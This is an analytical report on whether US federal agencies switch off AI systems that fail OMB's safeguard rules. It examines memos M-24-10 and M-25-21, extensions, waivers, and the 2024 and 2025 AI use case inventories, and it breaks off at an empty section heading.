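# Do US federal agencies switch off AI systems that break the government's own rules?

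## What the rule to switch off noncompliant AI requires

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence for tasks such as summarising reports, diagnosing patients and spotting fraudulent claims. Since March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for the rest of the executive branch, has required agencies to put safeguards around uses that can seriously affect people. Under the halt requirement, an agency must stop any such use that lacks these safeguards. OMB first wrote the requirement in memo M-24-10, under President Joe Biden, and wrote it again under President Donald Trump in memo M-25-21, which replaced the Biden memo in April 2025.

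The rule applies separately to each use case, meaning each specific way an agency uses AI. The halt requirement doesn't cover a language model that tidies an official's emails, but it may cover the same model when an agency relies on it to assess asylum applicants. Each agency's chief AI officer, a senior official, oversees its AI, keeps the list of its use cases and signs exemptions from the safeguards. Each agency therefore largely applies the rule to itself and reports to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

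### From a list of uses to a duty to stop

The idea of retiring unsuitable AI is older than either memo. In December 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020), which told agencies to list their non-classified, non-sensitive uses of AI every year and check them against nine principles, including accuracy, safety and transparency. If an application fell short, the agency had 120 days from finishing its list to write a plan to fix the application or "retire" it. The agency then had to "strive" to carry out the plan within another 180 days, subject to existing resource levels. This duty is fairly soft, because an agency short of staff or money could miss the 180-day deadline and still argue that it had obeyed.

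Agencies began publishing these lists, known as inventories, in June 2022, according to the Digital Government Hub. The trade news outlet FedScoop found many inconsistencies and delays in the early ones. The inventories have since grown, from roughly 700 use cases in a consolidated 2023 list to 2,133 from 41 agencies in 2024.

Congress wrote the AI inventory into law in December 2022. The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) requires OMB's director to make agencies keep and publish inventories for five years, but exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The act does not require agencies to stop using any AI system. The current requirement to stop using noncompliant AI exists only in OMB's memos, which a later director can rewrite without asking Congress.

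Shalanda Young, OMB's director under Biden, signed the first of them on March 28, 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to apply minimum practices to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, "or else stop using the AI until they achieve compliance". The public radio station WGLT (2024) reported that an agency without safeguards would have to stop unless it could prove the technology was necessary to its work. This fairly describes the waiver, but there were other exemptions.

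One of them was an extension of up to a year, which an agency could request from OMB if it could not feasibly meet the deadline for a particular use. The agency had to apply by October 15, 2024, explain why it could not comply, describe how it was containing the risk in the meantime, and give a plan for putting the practices in place. OMB would not renew an extension. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) also required agencies to state in their inventory entries for rights- and safety-impacting uses whether they had requested one.

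After the administration changed, Young's successor, Russell Vought, rescinded M-24-10 on April 3, 2025. His memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), merged M-24-10's two labels into one, "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets, or access to critical government services or things like housing, credit or jobs. The memo gave agencies 365 days to document the minimum practices for such uses. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

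A Republican administration that had set out to remove barriers to AI kept the halt requirement and stated it plainly. It also set a new deadline. Young's deadline had passed four months earlier, and any one-year extension would have run out by December 2025. Vought put no separate date on the sentence about discontinuing use, so it arguably bound agencies from the day he signed the memo. In practice, the effective deadline is April 3, 2026, the deadline for the safeguards in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*. Section 4 of M-25-21, which contains the halt requirement, provides no extensions.

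Two words in Vought's sentence affect what outsiders would see when an agency stops using AI. The duty applies to the AI "functionality", so an agency can turn off a scoring model and leave the claims system around it running. The agency must also stop "safely", which Vought did not define. The closest explanation is a footnote from Young, who left agencies to work out how to decommission AI already in use "without significant disruptions to essential government functions". Neither director said how many days a shutdown may take.

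### The minimum practices

An invented example makes the safeguards easier to picture. Suppose a benefits agency runs a tool that gives every claim a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of fraud, and staff hold payment on any claim above 80. Detecting fraudulent use of government services is on Vought's list of purposes for which OMB presumes AI to be high-impact, and it was on Young's list too. To keep the tool, the agency now has to meet seven practices:

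- It tests the tool before deployment and prepares plans to reduce the risks. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the agency can feed it claims and look at the scores.
- It completes an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing the tool comments on it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
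- It monitors the tool in use for adverse effects, including effects that may break privacy or civil rights law.
- It trains the staff who act on the scores.
- It provides suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits the harm from a malfunction.
- It gives claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An existing appeals process will do.
- It lets users and the public send feedback, where appropriate, and takes account of what they send.

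Young had required more, with nine practices for any covered use and six more for rights-impacting uses. Agencies had to test whether performance differed between demographic groups, consult affected communities, notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, and let people opt out in favour of a human. Some of this survives in a weaker form; for instance, the impact assessment still has to describe how the agency plans to deal with unlawful discrimination. Losing the opt-out doesn't affect tools used solely to detect or investigate fraud, because Young had already exempted them from it. But Vought's list also has no notice requirement, and Young had given "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of a decision that an agency must tell the person about.

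The qualifiers in the current list ("when practicable", "where appropriate") give the agency considerable discretion. An outsider who finds no fail-safe on the fraud tool has not necessarily found a breach, because the agency may have judged a fail-safe impracticable. A missing impact assessment is easier to prove than unsuitable oversight.

Agencies may have to switch off even a tool that meets all seven practices, because Vought also told them to stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks. For example, they should stop using a fraud score with an intolerable error rate even if its paperwork is complete.

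### The lawful outcomes for one tool

Suppose that April 3, 2026 arrives and the agency has to account for its fraud tool. Under M-25-21 and OMB's reporting instructions, the tool can lawfully end up in any of these positions:

| Outcome | Who decides | Who learns of it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool complies | The official who accepts the risk, after an internal review | OMB, through the inventory, accountability reviews or on request | An inventory entry with answers about the safeguards |
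| Waiver | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | OMB, within 30 days | A summary of the waiver and its justification |
| Not high-impact | "An appropriate agency official", in writing | The chief AI officer, and OMB on request | A summary of the finding and its justification |
| Pilot | The chief AI officer, who certifies it | OMB, through the inventory | An inventory entry, with no answers required about safeguards |
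| Outside the scope | The agency, applying the definitions | Nobody, under this memo | Usually nothing |
| Switched off | The agency (Vought named no particular official) | OMB, through the next inventory | An entry with the status "retired", for one year |

Agencies may withhold all or part of an entry if the law protects the information. OMB does not let them do so to hide inefficiency or violations of law, or to avoid embarrassment.

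A waiver exempts one use from one or more of the practices. To grant one, the chief AI officer must find, after a risk assessment specific to the system and its context, that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency work. In the example, the officer might waive public feedback on the grounds that it would teach fraudsters how the scoring works. OMB is notified of the waiver but does not have to approve it. The officer must recertify it every year, and can do so indefinitely. By contrast, the old extension came from OMB and lasted at most twelve months. If the agency withholds the use case from the public, it must still publish how many of its uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

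The agency might instead determine that the tool is not high-impact. That depends on whether the score is a "principal basis" for the decision. If staff hold every payment that scores above 80, it clearly is. If an investigator reads every file in full and the score only determines the order in which they are read, the agency can argue that it isn't. Human review alone is not enough to exempt the tool, since Vought wrote that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

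Both directors used "principal basis" in their definitions, but their lists of presumed purposes differ. Young's presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Vought's covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for it. An agency could therefore conclude that the presumption never applied to the sorting version of the tool, and might then see no need for a written determination. Under M-24-10, the chief AI officer had to make that determination personally, based on a documented risk assessment, and report it to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can make it and notify the chief AI officer, who may reverse it later.

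It is not entirely clear how agencies must report their determinations. In the body of M-25-21, chief AI officers give them to OMB on request, while in the table at its end, agencies report them directly. Agencies must also publish a summary of each determination, but OMB's 2025 reporting guidance gives a form and a date for waivers but not for determinations.

Vought's list of purposes presumed to be high-impact includes "pre-employment screening". But the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, has advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

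The pilot exemption is new in M-25-21. Young had encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing but did not exempt them from the practices. Vought required exempt pilots to be limited in scale and duration but set no figure for either. People should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency should apply the practices where practicable. The exemption is for a "proposed" use, so a new tool in two regional offices could qualify, but an agency that has used a tool to score every claim for three years would struggle to call it a pilot.

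The memo almost certainly covers the fraud tool. It excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, which is roughly a computer system for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. A separate policy covers that AI, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that Trump has been pressing national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memo also excludes basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop a particular application for agency use, as it would be for a team building a fraud score. The intelligence agencies are exempt from all the safeguards. The Defense Department's high-impact AI outside national security systems must follow the same practices as other agencies' high-impact AI, but the department does not have to list its use cases individually, so the public has no inventory to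 check for compliance.

Agencies leave the thinnest record when they switch a tool off. They must justify a waiver in writing, but they don't have to announce or explain that they obeyed the halt requirement. The use appears in the next inventory as "retired", which OMB defines as a use from the previous year's inventory whose development or use has since ended. The inventory form has no field for the reason. OMB asked for the retirement date in 2024 but dropped that question from the 2025 form. The form also has no status for a tool that an agency has paused while it finishes an impact assessment.

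Nearly all of this information comes from the agencies themselves. The two outside checks are the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, and inspectors general, each an independent watchdog inside a single agency. Both can examine records that the public never sees and publish what they find, but neither can order an agency to turn a system off. GAO reviewed the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, including OMB, but its recommendations are not binding. Claimants are in an even weaker position, because both memos state that they create no rights for the public.

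### When a stop counts as enforcement

Agencies drop software all the time, and most of the reasons have nothing to do with OMB. A "retired" entry therefore proves little by itself. A stop counts as enforcement of the halt requirement only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agency was using the system.
2. The rule covered that use.
3. A required safeguard was missing.
4. The agency stopped the use for that reason.
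5. The use stayed off.

If the agency cancels the fraud tool while a contractor is still building it, the first condition fails, because there was nothing to switch off. The second fails if the tool was a certified pilot or if its score was never a principal basis for a decision. The third fails if a valid waiver covered the missing safeguard. It also fails if the agency did all its testing, learned that the scores were useless and dropped the tool. The safeguards would have led to a good result, but the agency would have been in compliance throughout.

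The fourth condition is the hardest to establish. Suppose the tool had no impact assessment and the agency let the contract lapse in March 2026. The agency may have acted because of the April deadline, because the vendor raised its price, or because a new manager disliked the product. The timing suggests the deadline was the reason, but establishing that requires a document or an official's statement that connects the stop to the missing safeguard.

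The fifth condition needs care because the rule does not ban a tool permanently. OMB allows an agency that has turned off the score to turn it back on once the assessment is complete. An agency that turns the score off for a week around the deadline and restarts it with the assessment still missing has not complied.

The test is strict and does not measure what the rule achieves without a shutdown. For example, some agencies may have added an appeals process to keep a tool, or decided not to buy one they could not test. A low number of shutdowns could therefore mean that agencies made their systems comply in time, or that they left noncompliant systems running. Finding out which requires evidence about the systems that stayed on.

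## Extensions granted before the December 2024 deadline

Most of the AI uses covered by the halt requirement probably did not have to comply or stop by the first deadline, December 1, 2024, because OMB had already given agencies more time. The *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a summary on the website of the council of agencies' chief information officers (the CIO Council), gives totals as of December 16. Agencies had labelled 227 uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, and OMB had granted extensions of up to a year for 206 of them, or about 91 percent. That would leave only 21 uses that had to meet the rule on time.

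That percentage is too high, though it isn't clear by how much.

### How large a share had extensions

The count of 227 labelled uses came from an incomplete list. On December 17, 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) covered 37 agencies and 1,757 uses. OMB then added late submissions, and by January 23, 2025, the updated *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) covered 41 agencies and 2,133 uses, of which 351 carried the label. The four added agencies were the departments of Education, Justice and Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration. Only Justice had any labelled uses, and its 124 account for the whole rise from 227 to 351. If the number of extensions stayed at 206, the share of labelled uses with extensions falls to 59 percent.

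The choice between the two totals depends on whether the 206 already included extensions for Justice. It could have, because agencies had to request extensions by October 15, two months before their inventories were due. Figures for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) suggest that it did. In *AI at DHS*, Hysen (2024), the department's chief AI officer, wrote that OMB had approved five extensions there. OMB's list shows 34 labelled uses at DHS, so at least 29 had no extension. But if all 206 extensions had gone to uses among the 227, only 21 uses could have lacked one. At least eight extensions must therefore belong to uses outside the 227. Justice is the obvious candidate, although agencies can also report a use to OMB and withhold it from the public.

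At most 198 of the 227, or 87 percent, had extensions. The 59 percent figure is the better estimate for the fuller list, but it would be too low if OMB counted more extensions for the Justice Department after December 16.

OMB's summary does not divide the 206 extensions by agency. If they all went to uses among the 351 labelled ones, some minimums can still be worked out. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 145 labelled uses, Justice 124, DHS 34 and all other agencies together 48. VA must have held at least 29 extensions and Justice at least eight. VA's total would be as low as 29 only if Justice and every smaller agency had extensions for all of their labelled uses.

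Neither percentage is limited to AI in operation, because the inventories also include uses that agencies were still developing or had already retired, according to FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases*. Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) reports that VA had 130 uses in the "operation and maintenance" stage, but that figure includes both labelled and unlabelled uses. Hysen gave a separate figure for DHS's labelled uses, 29 of which were deployed. Of those, 24 complied and the other five had extensions, a share of 17 percent, which is far below the 91 percent figure.

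### What the extended uses lacked

A use with an extension could still have safeguards. According to the CIO Council, agencies most often sought more time for independent evaluation, mitigation of emerging risks, and the AI impact assessment. Yet a month later Martorana (2025), the federal chief information officer, reported in *AI in Action* that by December 16 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of labelled uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent.

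These figures make wholesale noncompliance unlikely. If more than 80 percent of the 227 uses had an impact assessment, at most 45 lacked one. Assuming that nearly all the extensions went to uses on the December list, about 150 extended uses would already have had an assessment, even if all 45 uses without one also had extensions. Agencies may have asked for more time in October and then finished the work by mid-December, or they may have needed the extension for a single missing practice.

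Other safeguards were less common. Martorana wrote that "nearly half" of rights-impacting uses had a process for people to appeal an outcome or opt out of the AI. Some of the others lawfully lacked one because of exemptions from the opt-out requirement. All of these numbers are based on agencies' own answers. Martorana also wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases", although it granted 206.

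### How ready the agencies were

The compliance plans that agencies owed OMB by September 23, 2024, help explain why so many needed more time. Only about half of agencies published one on time, according to *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2024). Tobin-Miyaji, a fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, found 31 plans from 50 agencies and judged most of them vague. The Department of Energy, for example, wrote that a working group would confirm that the minimum practices were in place, but gave no criteria for the group to apply and no steps to take if an AI use failed.

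Other plans describe processes that agencies were still setting up. The Department of Justice wrote that it "is establishing" department-wide processes for AI governance and risk management. The Office of Personnel Management (2024) planned a group of three officials who would draft an analysis of each proposed use and recommend a label. VA was further along. Its *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2025) describes an ethics assessment tool that was already written, though some of VA's regional health networks were still setting up the committees that would check AI locally.

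The Department of the Interior's *2024 DOI AI Compliance Plan* (2024) reported that the department had no rights- or safety-impacting AI uses. In January, the department still labeled none of its 180 uses that way. If those labels were right, it needed no extension and had nothing to switch off.

Ten weeks before the deadline, some agencies had not finished setting up the offices that would decide whether a use complied. OMB was partly responsible for the timetable, because it issued its reporting instructions in mid-August, two months before extension requests were due. In *Pioneering the Future*, an account of how VA compiled its inventory, Colón Vargas and Mathur (2024) described "significant challenges with timelines and guidance interpretation" and asked policymakers for earlier guidance.

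### The grounds for granting more time

OMB looked at three things in each request, according to the CIO Council:

- the agency's justification for missing the December 1 deadline;
- what the agency was doing to comply, and how it would limit the risks in the meantime;
- whether refusing the extension, and so forcing the AI offline, could interrupt critical government processes.

The interruption ground matters most for a rule about switching systems off. It depends on how much the agency relies on a system, and has little to do with how dangerous the system is or how hard the agency has tried to fix it. An agency can turn off the fraud score from the earlier example without anyone outside noticing if staff consult it only now and then. But if every payment waits for a score, turning it off stops the payments, and the agency has a much better case for keeping it on. OMB was therefore under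 the most pressure to approve requests where an agency had made a system essential before putting the safeguards in place.

Still, there is good reason to consider the harm of interrupting a system. Most of VA's labelled uses served health and medical purposes, and a VA spokesperson told Nextgov that many of the department's AI uses were medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Withdrawing a working diagnostic device because an internal evaluation is late could harm the patients the rule is meant to protect. FDA clearance doesn't show that VA monitors the device properly in its own hospitals, but it makes a temporary extension easier to defend.

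The five DHS extensions are less uniform. Hysen named all of them:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| CBP Translate | Translates informal conversations between Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers and the public |
| Babel | Searches social media and other open sources for information on people CBP officers have already singled out |
| Fivecast ONYX | Does similar searches for CBP |
| Passive Body Scanner | Helps find weapons and other concealed items on pedestrians at CBP facilities |
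| Video Analysis Tool | Picks out faces in video evidence so that investigators can compare them with federal databases |

Hysen said all five tools were missing safeguards because DHS needed more information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring. He did not explain why each tool had to stay on while DHS waited. The harm of turning a tool off is easy to see for a CBP scanner that looks for weapons, but less obvious for a translation app that officers do not use in formal interviews. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* criticised the department's inventory for also leaving out this explanation. It added that the extensions for Babel and Fivecast ONYX left the public with no information about the risks or what DHS was doing about them.

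OMB's summary also leaves out how many requests OMB refused, which would help show how strictly it reviewed the 206 it approved. If it refused none, the review may have been little more than a formality.

### Whether anyone switched anything off

OMB's summary does not include the number of AI uses that agencies stopped. At DHS, 24 of the labelled uses operating in mid-December were compliant, and the other five had extensions. Hysen mentioned one labelled use that DHS retired after December 1, but DHS had never deployed it.

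Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory* reports that DHS shut down "a handful" of AI programs by the end of 2024, including Asylum Text Analytics, which looked for signs of fraud in asylum claims. The timing fits the deadline but doesn't establish why DHS ended them. Fivecast ONYX had an extension, but Hysen said DHS would discontinue it in 2025 "due to budgetary constraints", a reason unrelated to the safeguards.

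At DHS, the deadline had its clearest effect on the Hurricane Score, a tool that stayed in use. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses it to estimate how likely a person released from detention is to break the terms of electronic monitoring. By Hysen's account, the tool had to comply by December 1 "or be shut down". The department's review found that ICE was not testing the score enough for bias. Hysen's team and ICE then compared scores with what people had actually done, found no bias by age, gender or nation of origin, and agreed that ICE would keep testing. Critics may doubt the result because the department was checking its own tool, but the threat of a shutdown seems to have led to a test that ICE would otherwise have skipped.

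### The deadline moves to April 2026

The DHS extensions ran until December 1, 2025, the latest date OMB allowed, although Hysen called them short and expected each tool to comply "much sooner". Extensions could not be renewed, so agencies across the government had until that date to bring each extended use into compliance, obtain a waiver for it or stop it.

The extensions' December 2025 expiry never took effect, because in April 2025 Vought replaced the 2024 memo under which they were granted. He set a new deadline of April 3, 2026, about four months after the old expiry. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* took this to mean that agencies could keep running high-impact systems until then. On that reading, a tool that missed the December 2024 deadline could run without the full safeguards for another 16 months.

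Agencies got the extra four months without having to request them. They also had less to finish, because independent evaluation, one of the practices for which they had most often wanted more time, was no longer a separate requirement. An internal reviewer's comments on the impact assessment replaced it.

The administration did not present any of this as relief for agencies running late. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated procurement for the government's slow adoption of AI.

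### An orderly phase-in, or a deadline that gave way

A defender of OMB could call these delays an orderly phase-in. Agencies had eight months to apply up to 15 new practices to systems they had bought or built without them. OMB required agencies to request more time separately for each use and to include a plan, and many of the extended uses already had an impact assessment. A new administration then rewrote the rules and gave agencies a year to adjust.

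The less generous reading is that neither deadline held. OMB excused most of the covered uses from the first, partly because switching them off would be disruptive, and the second, which was supposed to be final, ceased to apply before any agency had to meet it. Agencies might well expect the next deadline to move too.

The totals are consistent with both accounts. Telling them apart would require a history of each of the 206 uses, starting with the plans in the extension requests and the dates on which agencies completed each missing practice. If most of this work was finished by December 1, 2025, the extensions worked as intended and the reset changed little. If most of it was still incomplete that day, the new memo let agencies avoid choosing between compliance and a shutdown. OMB's replies to the requests would also help, especially any refusals and what the agencies did after them.

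Later inventories provide only limited evidence. In early 2026, weeks after the old extensions would have run out, FedScoop reported that the FBI had not completed the required risk practices for any of its deployed high-impact uses. That favours the less generous reading, but the FBI had grown from 19 AI uses to 50 in a year, so some of those systems may be too new to have had an extension. VA marked 72 uses as retired in its 2025 inventory, according to MeriTalk. Some of them may be extended uses that VA gave up on, but a "retired" entry alone isn't enough to establish that.

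## What the 2025 government-wide inventory records

OMB's inventory for 2025 is the fullest public list of AI in the US government, and the first that agencies filled in under Vought's memo. Of its 3,611 entries, agencies labelled 445 high-impact and marked 314 as retired. If agencies have been switching off systems that break the rule, some of those systems should be among the 314. But they are hard to identify, partly because of how agencies and OMB compiled the list.

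### How OMB compiled the list

OMB gave agencies until December 22, 2025 to submit their lists and until January 28, 2026 to post a public version. A 43-day government shutdown had delayed the posting date from December 2. OMB then combined the posted lists, according to its web page for the *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*. It published the result on April 14, as reported in Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

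Each entry is an agency's own answers to a questionnaire about one use of AI. OMB said it would work with agencies to review the required fields, but many of those fields were still empty when it published the data. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares OMB's files for 2023, 2024 and 2025. One question asks whether a system has an authorization to operate, the security approval that a federal computer system needs before it runs. Agencies answered it in only 46 percent of the 2025 entries where an answer was required.

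The inventory leaves out much of the federal government's AI, including the Defense Department's and the intelligence agencies' uses, national security systems, and most basic and applied research. Agencies can also withhold details, and did so for 24 entries, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online tally of OMB's data. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) says that the inventories also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

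Agencies report everyday uses of commercial AI in a separate file. An agency whose staff use a chatbot to summarise long reports, for example, can report this once for the whole agency, without describing any particular use. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft's Copilot in that file. An agency that uses a commercial product for a high-impact purpose must still give that use its own entry.

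The number of agencies the inventory covers is uncertain. Brookings counts 41, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 56. The larger number may include agencies that submitted only the commercial form or told OMB they use no AI.

### What agencies counted

Fewer than half of the 3,611 entries describe AI in full operation. AI Analytics counted 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, meaning that the agency was still developing or buying them, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed uses and 314 retired ones. The remaining 338 had no standard stage. Global Government Forum reported that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 uses, which matches AI Analytics' count only if all 338 are included as deployed or piloted.

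Three agencies reported 86 percent of the 445 high-impact uses, with 215 at VA, 114 at the Justice Department and 55 at DHS. The Department of Health and Human Services listed the most uses of any agency, 447, but labelled only two of them high-impact. Each agency decides which of its own uses to label high-impact, so an independent reviewer might arrive at a different total.

About half of the 445 high-impact entries were deployed. Das and colleagues report that 102 deployed high-impact entries, or 44.9 percent, left one of the safeguard questions blank, which implies about 227 deployed high-impact entries in total. These matter most for the halt requirement, because an agency can only switch off a system that is running.

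Reports of the inventory's growth differ because they use different totals for 2024. GovExec and Global Government Forum put growth at 105 percent, measured from the 1,757 uses that OMB had listed by mid-December 2024. Brookings put it at 69 percent, measured from the 2,133 uses that OMB listed in January 2025, after four late agencies had reported.

The lower figure is correct. Justice was among the late agencies, so the higher figure counts all 314 of its 2025 uses as new, although the department had reported 240 uses the year before.

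Even 69 percent overstates how much more AI the government was using. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the whole increase. NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI and was now reporting research projects it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the rise is about 51 percent. Uses with a safeguard label rose 27 percent, from 351 to 445, although the 2024 and 2025 labels differ slightly.

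### How many safeguards were missing

In the Brookings analysis, Valerie Wirtschafter found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Wirtschafter counted a use as lacking information if any required answer was missing or if the agency had marked a safeguard as "in process" on a system already in operation.

AI Analytics' tally helps to separate the two. It covers all 445 high-impact entries, with these answers for four of the safeguards:

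| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Agencies gave no answers for roughly seven in ten of the 445 high-impact systems, as AI Analytics concludes. However, OMB required these answers only for fully deployed uses, and about 218 of the 445 were not deployed. An agency that left the fields empty for a tool still in development had followed the instructions.

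If every answer about impact assessments came from a deployed use, as seems to be nearly the case, then 37 of the 227 deployed uses had a finished assessment (16 percent), 91 had one in progress (40 percent) and about 99 had a blank entry (44 percent). The "more than 85 percent" therefore combines two groups of similar size. Agencies reported unfinished work on a safeguard for one group and gave no answer for the other.

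VA filed 94 of the 102 deployed high-impact entries that left the question about potential impacts blank. Outside VA, few agencies left the impact assessment question blank, and roughly two-thirds of deployed high-impact uses had an assessment in progress. DHS, for example, was already using an AI tool to screen résumés when it wrote that "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment".

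An "in progress" answer is much better evidence than a blank, because the agency admits that a required safeguard is incomplete. The date of the answer determines whether it also shows a breach of the halt requirement.

### Before or after the deadline

OMB published the file 11 days after the April 3 deadline, and Brookings published its analysis the next day. Most of the answers are probably older than the file, because agencies had to post their lists by late January. OMB told agencies to update their entries as they came into compliance, but the combined file has no column for the date of the last revision.

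OMB almost certainly published VA's old answers after VA had replaced them. Around the deadline, VA posted a new version of its inventory in which it filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The total, 94, is exactly the number of blank VA entries that Das and colleagues counted in OMB's file.

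Other agencies' entries may be more recent, but the file alone does not show whether they are. The safest reading is that the 85 percent figure mostly describes the months before April 3, when agencies still had time to finish their safeguards. Even then, a blank broke OMB's reporting instructions, because the answer was due with the inventory. But the figure does not show that agencies were illegally running 85 percent of their deployed high-impact AI.

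As the second deadline approached, agencies reported finished impact assessments for only about one in six deployed high-impact uses, although they had known since March 2024 that such systems would need them.

### Why a blank proves so little

A blank can mean that the agency never put the safeguard in place, that the safeguard exists but nobody entered the answer, or that the agency was waiting to send a fuller update. OMB's file doesn't show which.

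A blank answer in the inventory may have little to do with the system itself. In 2024, VA described in detail the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, which draws on patients' medical records, from laboratory results to social history. It also listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the factors in the model. In 2025, VA left those questions blank, but Das and colleagues found no sign that the tool had changed.

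The same thing happened across whole departments. Justice left the question about security approval blank for all its uses in 2024 and answered it for all of them in 2025. Among the uses that Das and colleagues could follow from 2024 to 2025, 89 had an answer in the first year but not the second, and 84 of those were VA's. It is more likely that the two departments changed how they filled in the form than that both changed how they secured their systems at the same time.

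Some answers about safeguards also disappeared. Of 26 uses that had to report on an impact assessment in both years, nine had an answer in 2024 and a blank in 2025. Any assessment completed in 2024 would still exist despite the blank, though it may well have been out of date by 2025.

Still, a blank field shouldn't reassure anyone. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that VA might be taking as much care as before and publishing less about it, but the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence" that VA was being as careful. VA's later update doesn't show whether VA had finished the work long before or only just in time, because it could have filled in the fields quickly either way.

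Even completed fields can be uninformative or wrong. In many entries, the Justice Department answered each question about safeguards with the same statement, that the person responsible had "relied on DOJ AI governance practices". This indicates that a process exists, but not what it found about the tool. GAO also found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 early inventories it checked.

### What the retired entries contain

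The 314 retired entries make up 8.7 percent of the inventory, which FedScoop rounded to 9 percent. The "retired" status covers both systems that an agency switched off and projects that it abandoned before launch, so this share does not by itself show that agencies are weeding out bad systems.

Separating the two requires the 2024 inventory, because a retired entry in the 2025 file no longer records whether the use had been running. Das and colleagues linked 258 of the retired uses to their 2024 entries and found them at these stages:

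| Stage in the 2024 inventory | Uses retired in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 128 | 50% |
| Pilot | 29 | 11% |
| Deployed | 80 | 31% |
| Already retired | 21 | 8% |

Half of these uses had not gone into service when the agency filed its 2024 list. A few may have launched and closed during 2025, but for most there was probably nothing to switch off. Another 21 had ended before Vought wrote his memo. That leaves 80 deployed systems, and perhaps some of the 29 pilots, as possible cases of enforcement.

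Agencies retired 14 percent of the systems they had listed as deployed in 2024, compared with 24 percent of those in pre-deployment. Ordinary turnover would look roughly like this, since a project that nobody depends on yet is easier to drop.

A retirement can count as enforcement only if the halt requirement also covered the use. Das and colleagues did not divide the 80 deployed systems by impact label, so the number covered is unknown. Of 450 uses that were deployed in both years, 171, or 38 percent, had been labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024. If the same share applied to the 80, roughly 30 of them would have carried the label. The real number could be quite different, especially if agencies were more reluctant to give up their most consequential systems. Das and colleagues plan to release their linked data, which would allow an actual count.

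Even a firm count of 30 would be a count of possible enforcement cases, because a retirement counts as enforcement only if a safeguard was missing. Agencies don't have to answer the safeguard questions for uses they have retired, so the inventory no longer records the information that would show whether those systems complied. The 2024 entry may contain some of that information if the agency filled in the fields that year.

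The inventory also doesn't give the reason for each retirement. VA retired 72 uses, more than a fifth of all retirements across the government and almost one-third of VA's own 2024 list, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). VA told Air Force Times that it discontinues any use it cannot bring into compliance. Some of the 72 may have been retired for that reason, but VA's inventory doesn't identify any.

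### Losing track of a system

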